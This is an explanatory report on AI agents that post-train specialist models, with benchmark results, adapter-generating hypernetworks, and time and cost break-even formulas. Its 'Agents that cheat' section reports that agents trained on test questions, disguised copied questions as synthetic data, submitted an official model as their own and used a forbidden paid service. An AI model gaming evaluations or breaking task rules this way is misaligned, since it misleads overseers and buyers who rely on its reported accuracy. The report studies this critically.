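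w_i = [1 / (official_i − base_i)] / Σ_j [1 / (official_j − base_j)]

score = Σ_i w_i · agent_i

Here official_i, base_i and agent_i are the average scores on benchmark i. Raising a model from the base level to the official level on any one benchmark adds about 6.2 points to the total. On competition mathematics, the official versions average 29.2 and the base models 1.7, a gap of 27.5 points. The gap on function calling is 83.5 points, so one point in mathematics counts about three times as much as one point in function calling.

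The base models score 7.5 on this scale, and the official versions score 51.1. The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, closing a little over a third of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9.

Much of the early progress was not very impressive. The best agent's models scored 25.5% on the science test, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The base models scored 8.5% because many of their answers weren't in a usable form. Overall, the base models scored 18.1 without any training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format. After ten hours of work, the best agent's score was only five points higher than that. The researchers expected agents to reach about 30 just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, and thought going further would need better methods.

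In three cases, an agent beat the official version of the same model. On function calling, its Gemma 3 scored 89% against 67% for Google's version, and its SmolLM3 scored 91% against 84%. On the science questions, another Gemma 3 scored 33% against 31%. The official versions had used far more computing, but they also had to be good at conversation, safety and many other things. Drexler illustrates this advantage of specialization by comparing a race car with a bus. The 89% is reliable only if the check that cleared that run was, because the agent responsible, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on the test data in other function-calling runs.

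### What a framework adds to a plain agent

The harness made a large difference from the start. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 in a generic one. Several groups have since tried to raise scores by giving agents better procedures.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent instructions and scripts based on the habits of experienced engineers. The agent must look at the test format before preparing any data, check the data for errors, and use one standard training program instead of writing its own. It does a short trial before a long run. After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers, decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format, and records the result in a log that it consults before the next attempt.

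With GPT-5.4 as the agent, these procedures raised the score from 23.2 to 26.9. A weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 12.1 to 19.6. The first gain may be partly luck, since repeated runs of the same agent in the original study typically differed by one to four points. Yu and colleagues also removed one group of procedures at a time, using only the larger Qwen3 as the base model. The agent scored 32.6 with all the procedures and 26.7 with none, but only 20.2 when just the training procedures were removed. The parts may depend on one another, or results for a single base model may be too noisy to conclude much from.

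*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) addresses two other weaknesses. Agents tend to stay with the first method they try, usually plain fine-tuning on examples, and they often change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer first chooses candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent then proposes a change to the data or the training, a second carries it out, and a third compares the results before and after. Each round changes only one component, so if the score improves, that change is the likely cause.

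With GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, as the agent, TrainExplorer scored 39.0, compared with 31.7 for the same model in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness. TrainExplorer switched to a new training objective or data source in 37.5% of its successive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On the smaller Qwen3, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the library and to 34.2 without the rule of one change at a time, so both seem to help.

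| Benchmark | Base models | Best agent in Rank and colleagues (March) | *TrainExplorer* (November) | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Python programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
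| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted score | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents do best at building specialists for function calling, which has a strict format and an exact right answer. They do worst on competition mathematics, which needs long chains of reasoning, and on writing, where another language model judges the quality. Specialists built by people show a similar pattern.

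Plain agents have also improved as their models have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2 in OpenAI's ordinary harness, less than three points behind TrainExplorer. AutoTrainess seems to add little to newer models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave AutoTrainess's procedures to GPT-5.5, which scored 27.8, compared with 27.2 for the plain agent on the official leaderboard. They used a weaker graphics processor, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

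### Teaching a model to build models

Gao and colleagues also tried training the builder. They assembled 281 practice tasks, recorded leading models working on them, and fine-tuned smaller models on the successful recordings. Before fine-tuning, an open model with 35 billion weights completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 PostTrainBench builds, and scored 13.1. Afterwards, it completed at least one in all 28 and scored 30.0, about the same as GLM-5.2 in the same setup. A model with 9 billion weights also improved, but still failed to beat the untrained base model in 13 builds.

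Their recordings show ordinary failures, most of which an experienced engineer would have avoided. In 100 attempts with the standard procedures, agents produced 23 models that kept writing past the end of an answer because the end-of-answer marker was set incorrectly. In 22 attempts they used too little data, and in four they never handed in a model. Specific warnings reduced these numbers to 14, 3 and 0.

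Agents also differ in whether they use distillation, which means using a larger model to train the one they are building. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in 10 of 28 builds, most often for writing and health advice. Gao and colleagues found that large gains in writing often depended on distillation, which may be why writing scores were so low at first.

In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-5.3 in a similar way on 350 recorded builds. They also sorted the decisions in those recordings by type. Evaluation and diagnosis made up 38% and data preparation another 27%, so most decisions in building a specialist concern the data and the results, not the training itself. A language model judged 13% of the choices of data source to be flawed, compared with under 8% of decisions overall, even though every recorded build had succeeded.

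### The latest scores

PostTrainBench 1.2, the current version, dropped function calling and now has six benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues report its leaderboard as of November 5, 2026, for the larger Qwen3 only. The base model scores 15.5 and the official version 61.2. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the agents with 53.7, closing 83% of that gap, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.8. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the tests and weights have changed and they cover only one of the four base models.

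Fable 5.1's models beat the official version at writing, health advice and Python programming, and came within three points of it at school arithmetic. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from competition mathematics, where they scored 25.3 and the official version scored 53.3. For most of these tasks, an agent working alone on one graphics card can produce a specialist about as good as the developer's general version.

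The framework an agent runs in may still matter, since Claude Opus 5 scored 50.2 in one called Locus and 39.9 in Claude Code. About half of the difference comes from the Python test, where the Claude Code result is exactly the base model's score. PostTrainBench has assigned that score to builds that break the rules or make the model worse, so some of the gap probably reflects failed builds rather than better engineering.

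The official version of a small model is also a weak baseline. A customer would more likely compare the specialist with a leading general model, such as the one that built it, and that model would almost certainly outscore the specialist on these tests. These experiments show that agents can specialize a small model, but not that the result is worth having.

### Agents that cheat

In the original study, an automated judge checked each agent's code and data for broken rules. It flagged 23 cases of contamination among the agents added later in the study. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Others copied questions into "synthetic" examples, in one case with superficial changes that made the copying harder to see. One gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own work. Agents that broke the rules often knew them. One noted early in its run that it wasn't allowed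 to use a paid service to generate training data, then used it hours later after several failed attempts, probably because the instruction was no longer in its working memory.

Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the benchmark, blames the benchmark's design. The agent's only goal is a higher score, the easiest way to get one often breaks the rules, and the penalty comes afterward. Most commissioned work has the same structure. A customer sets a target, the builder has a strong incentive to reach it, and someone checks the work later, if at all.

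The consequences are worse for a buyer than for the benchmark's organizers. The organizers could read everything the agent did, and they gave flagged builds the base model's score. A clinic that receives a finished model and a report of 95% accuracy can't tell from these whether the model learned to sort letters or memorized the ones in the test, and it may not know whether the model is new. Misusing the paid service would also be more serious in a hospital, where a similar lapse could send patients' letters to an outside company.

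The obvious protection is a test that the builder never sees. If the clinic sets aside 200 labeled letters and the system gets 90% of them right, its true accuracy on similar letters is probably within about four points of that. This takes much less labeling than training does, and memorizing other letters won't help the system pass. But such a test is a weak check on rare cases. If only 20 of the letters are urgent and the system catches them all, it could still be missing as many as one urgent patient in seven. *TrainExplorer* recommends that people review trained models before anyone uses them in sensitive applications. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the human work that an automated service was supposed to save.

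### Requests that come without a test

Even an honest agent in PostTrainBench can score its current model as often as it likes on the benchmark that will decide its result, which a real builder often couldn't do. TrainExplorer submits whichever version scored highest. The competition mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and choosing the best of many versions favors versions that happen to suit these problems. *TrainExplorer* scores the chosen model three more times, which removes some of the luck, but the model still has the advantage of having been selected on the same questions.

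The agents also rely heavily on the test to decide what to do. Yu and colleagues looked at which actions most often preceded an improvement and found that many made the training data or the prompt look more like the benchmark. This can be legitimate, since a clinic also wants answers in its own format, but someone has to supply examples of that format. When the researchers removed the evaluation procedures, the score fell from 32.6 to 24.0, although the agent could still run the scoring program. An agent without a scoring program would presumably do even worse.

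Agents can do some of the work of setting up a test. To create their practice tasks, Gao and colleagues had agents search recent research papers for data sets, work out how the original researchers had measured success, and write programs to reproduce those measurements. They started with 547 candidates and ended with 281 usable tasks. However, every task started from a measure that someone had already defined. Gao and colleagues also threw out tasks where a language model's grades varied too much from one attempt to the next. Many real requests would fail the same filter. For example, a hospital might want letters that patients find reassuring, and no published measure would show whether a draft meets that goal.

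Private data are a further obstacle. The agents in PostTrainBench could find thousands of mathematics problems and programming exercises online, but a clinic keeps its past decisions in its own files. An agent can write imitation letters, but it would have to guess how this clinic ranks them, and Gao and colleagues treat almost entirely synthetic training data as a warning sign.

The clinic's request is easier than most. An agent could read the old letters, draft definitions of the categories, and show the doctors where their past decisions conflict with those definitions. But the doctors would still have to settle their disagreements, because until they do, a builder has no correct answers to use for training.

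## How long must a user wait for a new system and for its answers?

A new system takes anywhere from a fraction of a second to ten hours or more to build, depending on the method. How long it takes to answer depends mostly on the size of its model. Some recent methods produce an adapter almost instantly, but the adapter runs on the same base model, so the answers come no faster. Getting both a fast build and fast answers requires a small base model, and the small models that can be specialized in seconds are still less accurate than the best general models.

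### When a long build saves time

Suppose a user has n queries and runs them one after another. A general system answers each in t_g seconds. A specialist answers each in t_s seconds but first takes B seconds to build. The total times are:

general system: n · t_g

specialist: B + n · t_s

They are equal when

n = B / (t_g − t_s)

If a build takes ten hours, the limit for agents in PostTrainBench, and the general system needs 3 seconds per answer while the specialist needs 0.3, the specialist makes up the build time after n = 36,000 / 2.7, or about 13,300 queries. The general system would answer that many in about eleven hours, so a user with less than eleven hours of continuous work would finish sooner without a specialist. The Chilean hospital's system for sorting referrals handled 4,472 referrals in seven months. At that rate, it would take 21 months to handle 13,300.

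Preparation can take longer than training. If the clinic spent two weeks collecting and labeling letters before a ten-hour build, the break-even point would rise to about 460,000 queries.

The formula also puts the break-even point too low when queries don't depend on each other, because a provider can run many of them at once. If both systems handle 100 queries at a time, the general system finishes the list 100 times sooner, but the build still takes ten hours, so the break-even point rises to 1.3 million queries. The original figure applies best to work where each query needs the previous answer, such as an agent taking thousands of steps. A clinic's letters arrive throughout the day, and nobody there would notice a saving of 2.7 seconds per letter.

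### Building an adapter in one pass

Fine-tuning is slow because the training program must run the model on examples, measure its errors, and adjust its weights slightly, many times over. Developers of a hypernetwork do this work in advance, training it on many tasks until it can take a description of a new task and output suitable weights. Each new task then needs only one forward pass, in which the description goes through the network once.

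This would be impractical if the hypernetwork had to output every weight of a large model. With LoRA, it has to output only the two thin tables, B and A, that make up the correction to a table of weights W:

ΔW = BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 table at rank 16 (r = 16), B and A together contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. For a model with 32 layers and one such table adapted in each, the hypernetwork outputs 4.2 million numbers instead of 537 million. However, the adapter can change the output in only 16 independent directions, because A compresses each input x from 4,096 numbers to 16 before B expands those 16 into a correction to the output. This seems to be enough for many tasks.

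Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, used this approach to turn a short description of a task into an adapter. Their hypernetwork receives the description as a vector, along with a code for each layer of the base model, and outputs the A and B for that layer. They trained it either to reproduce existing adapters for particular tasks or to reduce the errors in the base model's answers when a generated adapter was attached. The second method worked better for new tasks.

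*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results for a version trained on 479 tasks with 128 examples each. The base model was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It averaged 55.8% across ten reasoning benchmarks with a plain prompt, 60.6% with the task description added, and 67.7% with an adapter generated from the description.

A single shared adapter accounted for most of that last gain. It was trained on all 479 tasks together, used unchanged on every benchmark, and scored 66.3%. Generating a separate adapter for each benchmark added only 1.4 points. On eight of the benchmarks, the researchers also trained ordinary adapters on examples of each task. These averaged 75.8%, compared with 73.9% for the generated adapters and 71.9% for the shared one on the same benchmarks. Generating an adapter from a description alone therefore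 gave about half the improvement over the shared adapter that training on task examples did.

Text-to-LoRA does less well when a task is unlike those it trained on or is vaguely described, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *LatentSkill* (2026) includes a harder test on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. The researchers trained a Text-to-LoRA hypernetwork on recorded games and gave it written instructions for each kind of chore. The resulting agent succeeded in 47.8% of the test's "unseen" games. The base model succeeded in 56.0% with the same instructions in its prompt and no adapter. LatentSkill's own hypernetwork reached 69.4%, so the poor result may be specific to Text-to-LoRA's design, though researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own.

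### Storing a document in an adapter

A clinic may have a long document, such as its triage guidelines, instead of a short description. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork for this case. The base model first answers questions with a document in its prompt. The hypernetwork then reads the document and outputs an adapter, and the adapted model answers the same questions without the document. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to bring these answers closer to the base model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used in ordinary distillation. Training used about 3.2 million texts and a base model with 2 billion weights.

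The finished hypernetwork produces an adapter in about 0.2 seconds. On one test with long documents, training an ordinary adapter for each document took between 73 and 465 seconds, depending on how many practice questions a model wrote for the document. The hypernetwork's adapters were also often better. On 100 questions about short passages, they reached 86.6% of the score that the base model gets with the passage in its prompt. Ordinary adapters trained on 100 practice questions per passage took over ten minutes and reached 65.0%. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary adapters would score higher than the hypernetwork's if trained on hundreds or thousands of practice questions, but would take much longer.

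Leaving the document in the prompt usually gave better answers than either kind of adapter. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on texts of up to 2,344 tokens and tested it on documents of up to 32,000. On one set of long documents, it kept 86% of the score achieved with the document in the prompt, but on two others it kept only about half. Its adapters also made answers to unrelated questions worse. When the hypernetwork was given the sentence "You are a useful assistant" as its document, the model's score on questions it had to answer from memory fell from 0.20 to 0.10. An ordinary adapter trained on the same sentence did not lower the score. Every question in the hypernetwork's training concerned the document, and the researchers suspect it learned to treat all questions that way.

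### Storing a skill

In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) generate adapters from "skills," written procedures that tell an agent how to do a kind of work. They started with a hypernetwork that already had general training in turning text into adapters, then trained it in three more stages. In the first, it learned from about 100,000 skills to produce adapters that let the base model recite a skill, with extra weight on code, procedures and instructions. In the second, it learned from examples of models applying skills to tasks. In the third, it learned from long recordings of a coding agent that planned, ran tools and checked its work.

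They tested the result on ALFWorld and on SkillEval, a set of agent tasks that each require one to three skills. The base models were three versions of Qwen.

| Test and base model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Generated adapter | Ordinary adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4 billion weights | 26.6 | 24.5 | 90.2 | 82.1 |
| ALFWorld, 8 billion | 56.6 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| ALFWorld, 9 billion | 57.3 | 63.5 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
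| SkillEval, 4 billion | 58.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| SkillEval, 8 billion | 43.6 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| SkillEval, 9 billion | 60.2 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |

Generated adapters did much better than prompting on ALFWorld, but prompting was a weak baseline there. The smallest model did slightly worse with the written skill than with none. Ordinary adapters came close to the generated ones on the two larger models, so much of the gain probably comes from training on relevant examples rather than from making a new adapter for each skill. On SkillEval, ordinary adapters scored higher than generated ones on two of the three models, and the generated adapter's lead on the third is within the variation between runs.

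The same experiments show that a hypernetwork can do badly on unfamiliar work. Before the three extra stages, the general-purpose hypernetwork's adapters made all three models worse at ALFWorld than they were with no adapter. The 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 56.6% to 18.6%. The quality of an instant build therefore depends on the hypernetwork's earlier training, and a user with an unusual task can't easily know in advance whether that training covers it.

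Zhao and colleagues also had to train a separate hypernetwork for each base model, so a provider must repeat the work when it moves to a newer base. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork with a shared core and only thin layers specific to each base. It generates adapters for a version of DeepSeek V4 with 284 billion weights, twenty times the size of any earlier target. With an adapter made from an unseen document, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without one. The developers have not yet tested it on real tasks.

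When builds are this short, a specialist can be replaced in the middle of a job. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts a task, a supervising model writes down what went wrong, and a hypernetwork turns the criticism into a new adapter for the next attempt. On ALFWorld, the agent's success rate was 13.9% higher than with Reflexion, an older method that puts such criticism in the prompt.

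### Faster answers need a smaller model

Like other fine-tuning, an adapter doesn't reduce the arithmetic that its base model does for each word. If the software keeps the adapter separate from the base weights, the model does slightly more, about 0.8% in the example above. In the break-even formula, t_g − t_s is then zero or negative, so no number of queries can recover the time spent on even a one-second build, and the reason to build such an adapter is to get better answers.

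An adapter can still save some time by shortening the prompt. *LatentSkill* reports 63.9% fewer prompt tokens per step on ALFWorld because the instructions were in the adapter instead of the prompt, but the model did not write its answers any faster.

For a larger saving, the builder has to specialize a smaller model. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to do this for small text tasks, such as flagging urgent emails or repairing badly formatted data. A developer describes the task in ordinary language. A model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description and adds examples, and another of the same size generates an adapter for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. The build takes 2.33 seconds. The small model then runs on a laptop at about 30 tokens per second, so once it has read the input, it can write a short label in a tenth of a second.

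On the researchers' own benchmark, the adapted model answered 73.8% of the questions correctly. The same model got 9.8% with a prompt alone, and a prompted Qwen model with 32 billion weights got 68.7%. On 1,618 task descriptions that users had submitted, the adapted model and the Qwen model were about even, at 50.7% and 51.9%.

GPT-5.2 scored 96.1% on the benchmark, but that score is inflated because GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and reference answers. It had no such advantage on four public data sets for detecting spam and judging reviews, and it still led the specialist by 3 to 16 points. So a specialist built in two seconds can match a general model fifty times its size, but it still scores below a leading general model.

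A slightly longer wait makes the system much more accurate. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) starts with the adapter that Program-as-Weights generates and then trains it. Two general models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, write 2,400 examples of the task, and the adapter trains on them for 100 steps. To save time, training starts as soon as the first examples arrive. The whole build took 50.9 seconds on a recent data-center processor and 99.2 seconds on a cheaper one. On a set of hard tasks, the trained adapters answered 83.6% correctly, compared with 22.4% for adapters from the 3.5-second build.

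The comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes only tasks on which the faster method had produced no exact matches. Training would presumably add less on ordinary tasks. Still, the extra 47 seconds matter little to anyone who will use the result more than a few times. If a specialist saves 2.7 seconds per answer, users recover the time spent on a 50.9-second build after 19 queries, and on a 3.5-second build after two.

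### When a late answer is useless

Some tasks have a deadline for every answer. A self-driving car that takes three seconds to detect a pedestrian has failed, however good its decisions are. For such tasks, a specialized system that meets the deadline is better than a general system that misses it, regardless of the total time.

Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, built a highly specialized controller for the 1993 shooting game DOOM. It has 1.3 million weights and runs on an ordinary processor. It receives each view of the game as a 40-by-25 grid of characters that represent brightness, plus the distance to each point, and chooses among shooting, moving forward, and turning left or right. The researchers trained it on 31,645 frames, labeled with the keys pressed, from about two hours of play by one of them. They compared it with four general language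 models, which received the same information as text, in a scenario where enemies approach a circular arena from every side.

| System | Time per decision | Episodes | Total kills | Kills per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized controller | 31 milliseconds | 10 | 178 | 17.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 920 milliseconds | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.3 seconds | 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Nemotron-120B | 8.9 seconds | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
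| GPT-4o-mini | 646 milliseconds | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The game required a decision every 114 milliseconds. The controller can meet that pace, but even the fastest language model took more than five times that long. This is good evidence that a tiny specialized system can work at speeds these general models can't reach.

The kill counts are weaker evidence. Golchinfar and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to slow responses, but the game seems to have waited for each answer. Nemotron made an average of 88 decisions per episode. At 8.9 seconds each, these would take 13 minutes, but an episode lasts at most a minute. If the game did wait, the scores mainly reflect how well each system chose its actions, and the language models would do even worse in a game that kept running.

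The test also put the language models at a disadvantage. Their prompt explained the characters and the permitted actions but never stated the goal, so it may have given GPT-4o-mini no reason to shoot. The models had no memory of earlier frames and had to read a picture made of text characters, although the researchers say all four can process images. None was a leading model in 2026. The controller had trained on the same scenario it was tested on, and Golchinfar and colleagues say it would need more training data for other levels.

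They also ran a slower version, with one decision every 571 milliseconds, to reduce the language models' disadvantage. The controller's total fell from 178 kills to 10, and the four language models managed 6 between them. The controller lost most of its lead, which suggests that acting often matters a great deal in this game. That would give small models an advantage even when a larger one would choose each action just as well.

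### Models that nobody has used lately

A finished specialist may still be slow to answer its first query. A model can run only when its weights are in the computer's working memory, and a provider with thousands of specialists can't keep all of them there. Drexler's lookup finds the right service among millions in milliseconds, but the provider must still load that service's weights if they aren't already in memory.

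The loading delay depends mainly on file size. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.48 seconds to load their 0.6-billion-weight model on a laptop. A separate model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 14 gigabytes and takes 7 seconds to load if the machine reads 2 gigabytes per second. If this specialist then answers in 0.3 seconds, the user waits 7.3 seconds in total, longer than for a general system that takes 3 seconds.

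If a share p of queries finds the specialist unloaded, and loading takes L seconds, its average response time is

t_s + p · L

With the numbers above, the specialist is faster on average only if fewer than 39% of its queries require loading. A popular specialist easily meets this condition, but one that gets a single request a day probably doesn't, and building systems on request tends to produce many rarely used specialists. A general system rarely needs to be loaded for a query, because someone is nearly always using it.

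Adapters reduce the delay because one base model can stay in memory and serve many of them. Each adapter in Program-as-Weights is a 23-megabyte file, which the same machine could read in about a hundredth of a second. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that switching adapters in the middle of a conversation can invalidate the model's stored calculations for the text so far, so the model may have to process that text again.

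### Letting a general model answer first

The simplest remedy for a long build is to have a general model do the work until the specialist is ready. In the ten-hour example, the general system answers 12,000 queries during the build, and the specialist takes over from there. For more than 12,000 queries, the total time is

B + (n − B / t_g) · t_s

At the break-even point of 13,300 queries, this comes to 10.1 hours, compared with 11.1 hours for either system alone. For fewer than 12,000 queries, it equals the general system's time. The user never waits longer than with the faster system alone, if the build doesn't slow down the general system.

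The service that Deng and colleagues run is already close to this arrangement. It builds the system in the background and shows the user its progress. Its two teacher models write the training examples, so they can do the task from the start and could also answer the user's first queries.

While the clinic waited for its specialized model, a general model could sort letters from the first day. Doctors would correct its mistakes, and their corrections would become training labels for the specialized model. The clinic could then run both models on the same letters for a few weeks and switch only if the specialized model agreed with the doctors at least as often as the general model did.

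This remedy works only if a standing general system can already do the task acceptably, so it makes on-demand specialists more practical but still requires the general system. It also fails in some of the cases where a specialist is most valuable. A general model that takes 646 milliseconds per decision can't stand in for a controller that must act every 114 milliseconds. A hospital that wants a specialist because patients' letters may not leave the building can't send them to an outside model while it waits.

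## When does a specialist repay the cost of building it?

A specialist built for short, routine decisions usually has to handle hundreds of thousands or millions of them to repay its cost. Providers of general models already charge so little for such decisions that a specialist saves only a fraction of a cent on each one. Their prices are also falling quickly, so a specialist that would repay its cost in three years at today's prices may never do so.

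The calculation has the same form as the one for time. If a specialist costs F to build, and a query costs c_g on the general system and c_s on the specialist, the break-even volume is

N = F / (c_g − c_s)

If the general system costs $4 per thousand queries and the specialist costs $0.30, the specialist saves $3.70 per thousand. A $10,000 build pays for itself after about 2.7 million queries.

The build cost F has several parts:

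- *Data.* Someone has to collect, clean and label the examples. If a doctor earning $100 an hour labeled 1,264 letters, as many as the British arthritis project used, at two minutes each, the labels would cost about $4,200.
- *Training.* The bill depends on the size of the base model and the amount of text it processes, and it is often the smallest part.
- *Testing.* A buyer needs a separate set of labeled cases, and people to look at the errors.
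- *Engineering time.* This covers preparing the training run and connecting the finished model to other software. AI agents can now do much of the training work.
- *Maintenance.* The owner has to monitor the model and retrain it when the task or the inputs change.

Maintenance continues for as long as the specialist is in use, so it is easier to subtract it from the savings. With V queries a year, a yearly maintenance cost of m, and F now covering only the initial build, the payback time in years is

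T = F / (V · (c_g − c_s) − m)

At a million queries a year, the specialist in the example above saves $3,700 a year and repays its $10,000 build cost in 2.7 years. If maintenance costs $2,000 a year, repayment takes 5.9 years, and if it costs $3,700, the specialist never repays the build cost. A general system also needs some maintenance, because its users must retest their prompts whenever the provider retires a model, so m should include only the difference between the two systems' maintenance costs.

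### A thousand decisions for one shift

The best recent example is in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026), which studies software that decides which caregivers a home-care agency should contact to fill a client's shift. An agency may have hundreds of caregivers to ask. The software sends a separate request for each one to GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest general models, which returns yes or no with a reason, based on the details of the shift and the caregiver's record. One shift can require up to 1,000 of these decisions. Fixed rules don't work well here because the records are often incomplete or contradictory, and agencies disagree about what counts as a conflict.

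Wang postpones building the specialist until the task has stopped changing. An early version of the software approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated minor notes in their profiles as reasons to exclude them. Changing one line of the prompt raised this to 40. With a trained specialist, each such correction would have taken days or weeks. Once the decisions were satisfactory, Wang used 11,621 of them, from 17 organizations, to train adapters for two sizes of Qwen3. Collecting the labels took little extra work because the general model had already produced them in ordinary use. Wang excluded from the training data any rejections that didn't give a serious conflict as the reason.

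The version with 8 billion weights matched the recorded decisions in 91.3% of held-out cases. When GPT-5.4-nano was run again on 150 of its earlier prompts, it gave the same decision only 72.7% of the time. That rate is poor, since a program that approved everyone would have matched about 65% of the recorded decisions. The specialist seems to have learned the general model's usual judgment without most of its inconsistency.

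A professional scheduler then reviewed 192 cases without knowing which system had made which decision, including all 77 in which the specialist differed from the recorded decision. The scheduler sided with the specialist in 48 of those 77. When the cases were weighted to represent the whole test, the specialist was right in 88.8% and the general model in 86.6%. The specialist wrongly excluded fewer suitable caregivers (2.4% against 9.8%) but approved more unsuitable ones (27.3% against 19.9%), so an agency mainly concerned with not sending unsuitable caregivers might still prefer the general model. Because there was only one scheduler and the gap was about two points, it is safest to treat the two systems as about equally good.

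Their costs differ much more. A thousand decisions cost $1.90 to $7.70 with GPT-5.4-nano and $0.19 to $0.38 with the specialist, if the specialist runs on a rented processor that is always busy. The specialist therefore saves $1.52 to $7.51 per thousand decisions. The table shows the break-even volume for two assumed build costs. The lower one would cover only Wang's training run of about a billion tokens at $0.30 per million. The higher one adds nearly 100 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

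| Build cost | Decisions to break even, smallest saving | Decisions to break even, largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 197,000 | 40,000 |
| $10,000 | 6.6 million | 1.3 million |

The $10,000 build would break even after 1,300 to 6,600 shifts with 1,000 caregivers each. A software company that handles ten such shifts a day for its customers would reach that point in roughly four months to two years. An agency that handles two a week would need almost 13 years at best.

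These costs are estimates. The specialist had not yet handled live requests when Wang wrote, and its cost is estimated from its speed in a test. That test covered only 880 of the 1,604 held-out cases, because the prompts in the others were too long for the server as Wang had set it up. Running those longer prompts on the specialist would raise its estimated cost. Otherwise, the company would have to keep sending those cases to the general model.

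### Paying less for a repeated prompt

Wang's cost range for GPT-5.4-nano is wide because the lower figure includes the savings from *prompt caching* and the higher one does not. Before a language model answers, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token, known as the *KV cache*. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the provider can reuse those results and charge less for that part. Caching suits the home-care software because a thousand prompts about one shift can begin with the same instructions and shift description.

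Caching reduces the general model's cost by 75% in this case. If the specialist costs $0.30 per thousand decisions, caching raises the volume at which a $10,000 build pays for itself from 1.35 million decisions to 6.25 million. It also weakens the case for using an adapter to shorten the prompt.

Cached text still costs money. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a list of resources for company founders, gives a price of $0.10 per million cached input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, five thousand tokens of instructions would cost $0.50 per thousand queries, which is more than Wang's specialist costs in total. Caching doesn't reduce the charge for the new part of each prompt or for the model's answer, including any reasoning it writes first. Providers also keep cached results for a limited time, so a clinic whose letters arrive hours apart might pay the full price for each.

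### Idle processors

A rented processor costs the same whether or not it has any work. If the specialist costs c_full per query on a processor in constant use, and the owner uses only a share u of its capacity, the true cost is

c_s = c_full / u

The specialist is then cheaper only if u is greater than c_full / c_g. With Wang's figures, the owner must use at least 10% to 20% of the processor's capacity to beat the general model's cached price, and 2.5% to 5% to beat its uncached price. At 10% use, the specialist costs $1.90 to $3.80 per thousand decisions, which is one to two times the cached price.

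A specialist can need a large number of queries to repay the cost of building it. If the processor it runs on rents for $2 an hour, a year of continuous use costs $17,520, which would buy 9.2 million decisions from GPT-5.4-nano at the cached price. A company that makes fewer decisions than that a year would spend less with the general model, even if it got the specialist for free. It could rent the processor only for the busiest hours, but then the specialist wouldn't be available for the rest of the day.

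### Many specialists on one base model

Sharing is a better solution, since one copy of a base model can serve many adapters. With the notation used earlier, an adapted model turns an input x into

Wx + BAx

The first term, Wx, uses the same weights W for every specialist and contains nearly all the arithmetic. Serving software can therefore batch requests for different specialists, computing Wx for all of them together and the small correction BAx separately for each. As *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains, such software can add or remove requests after every token, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one. Batching saves money because a processor generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can use each weight it fetches from W for every request in the batch.

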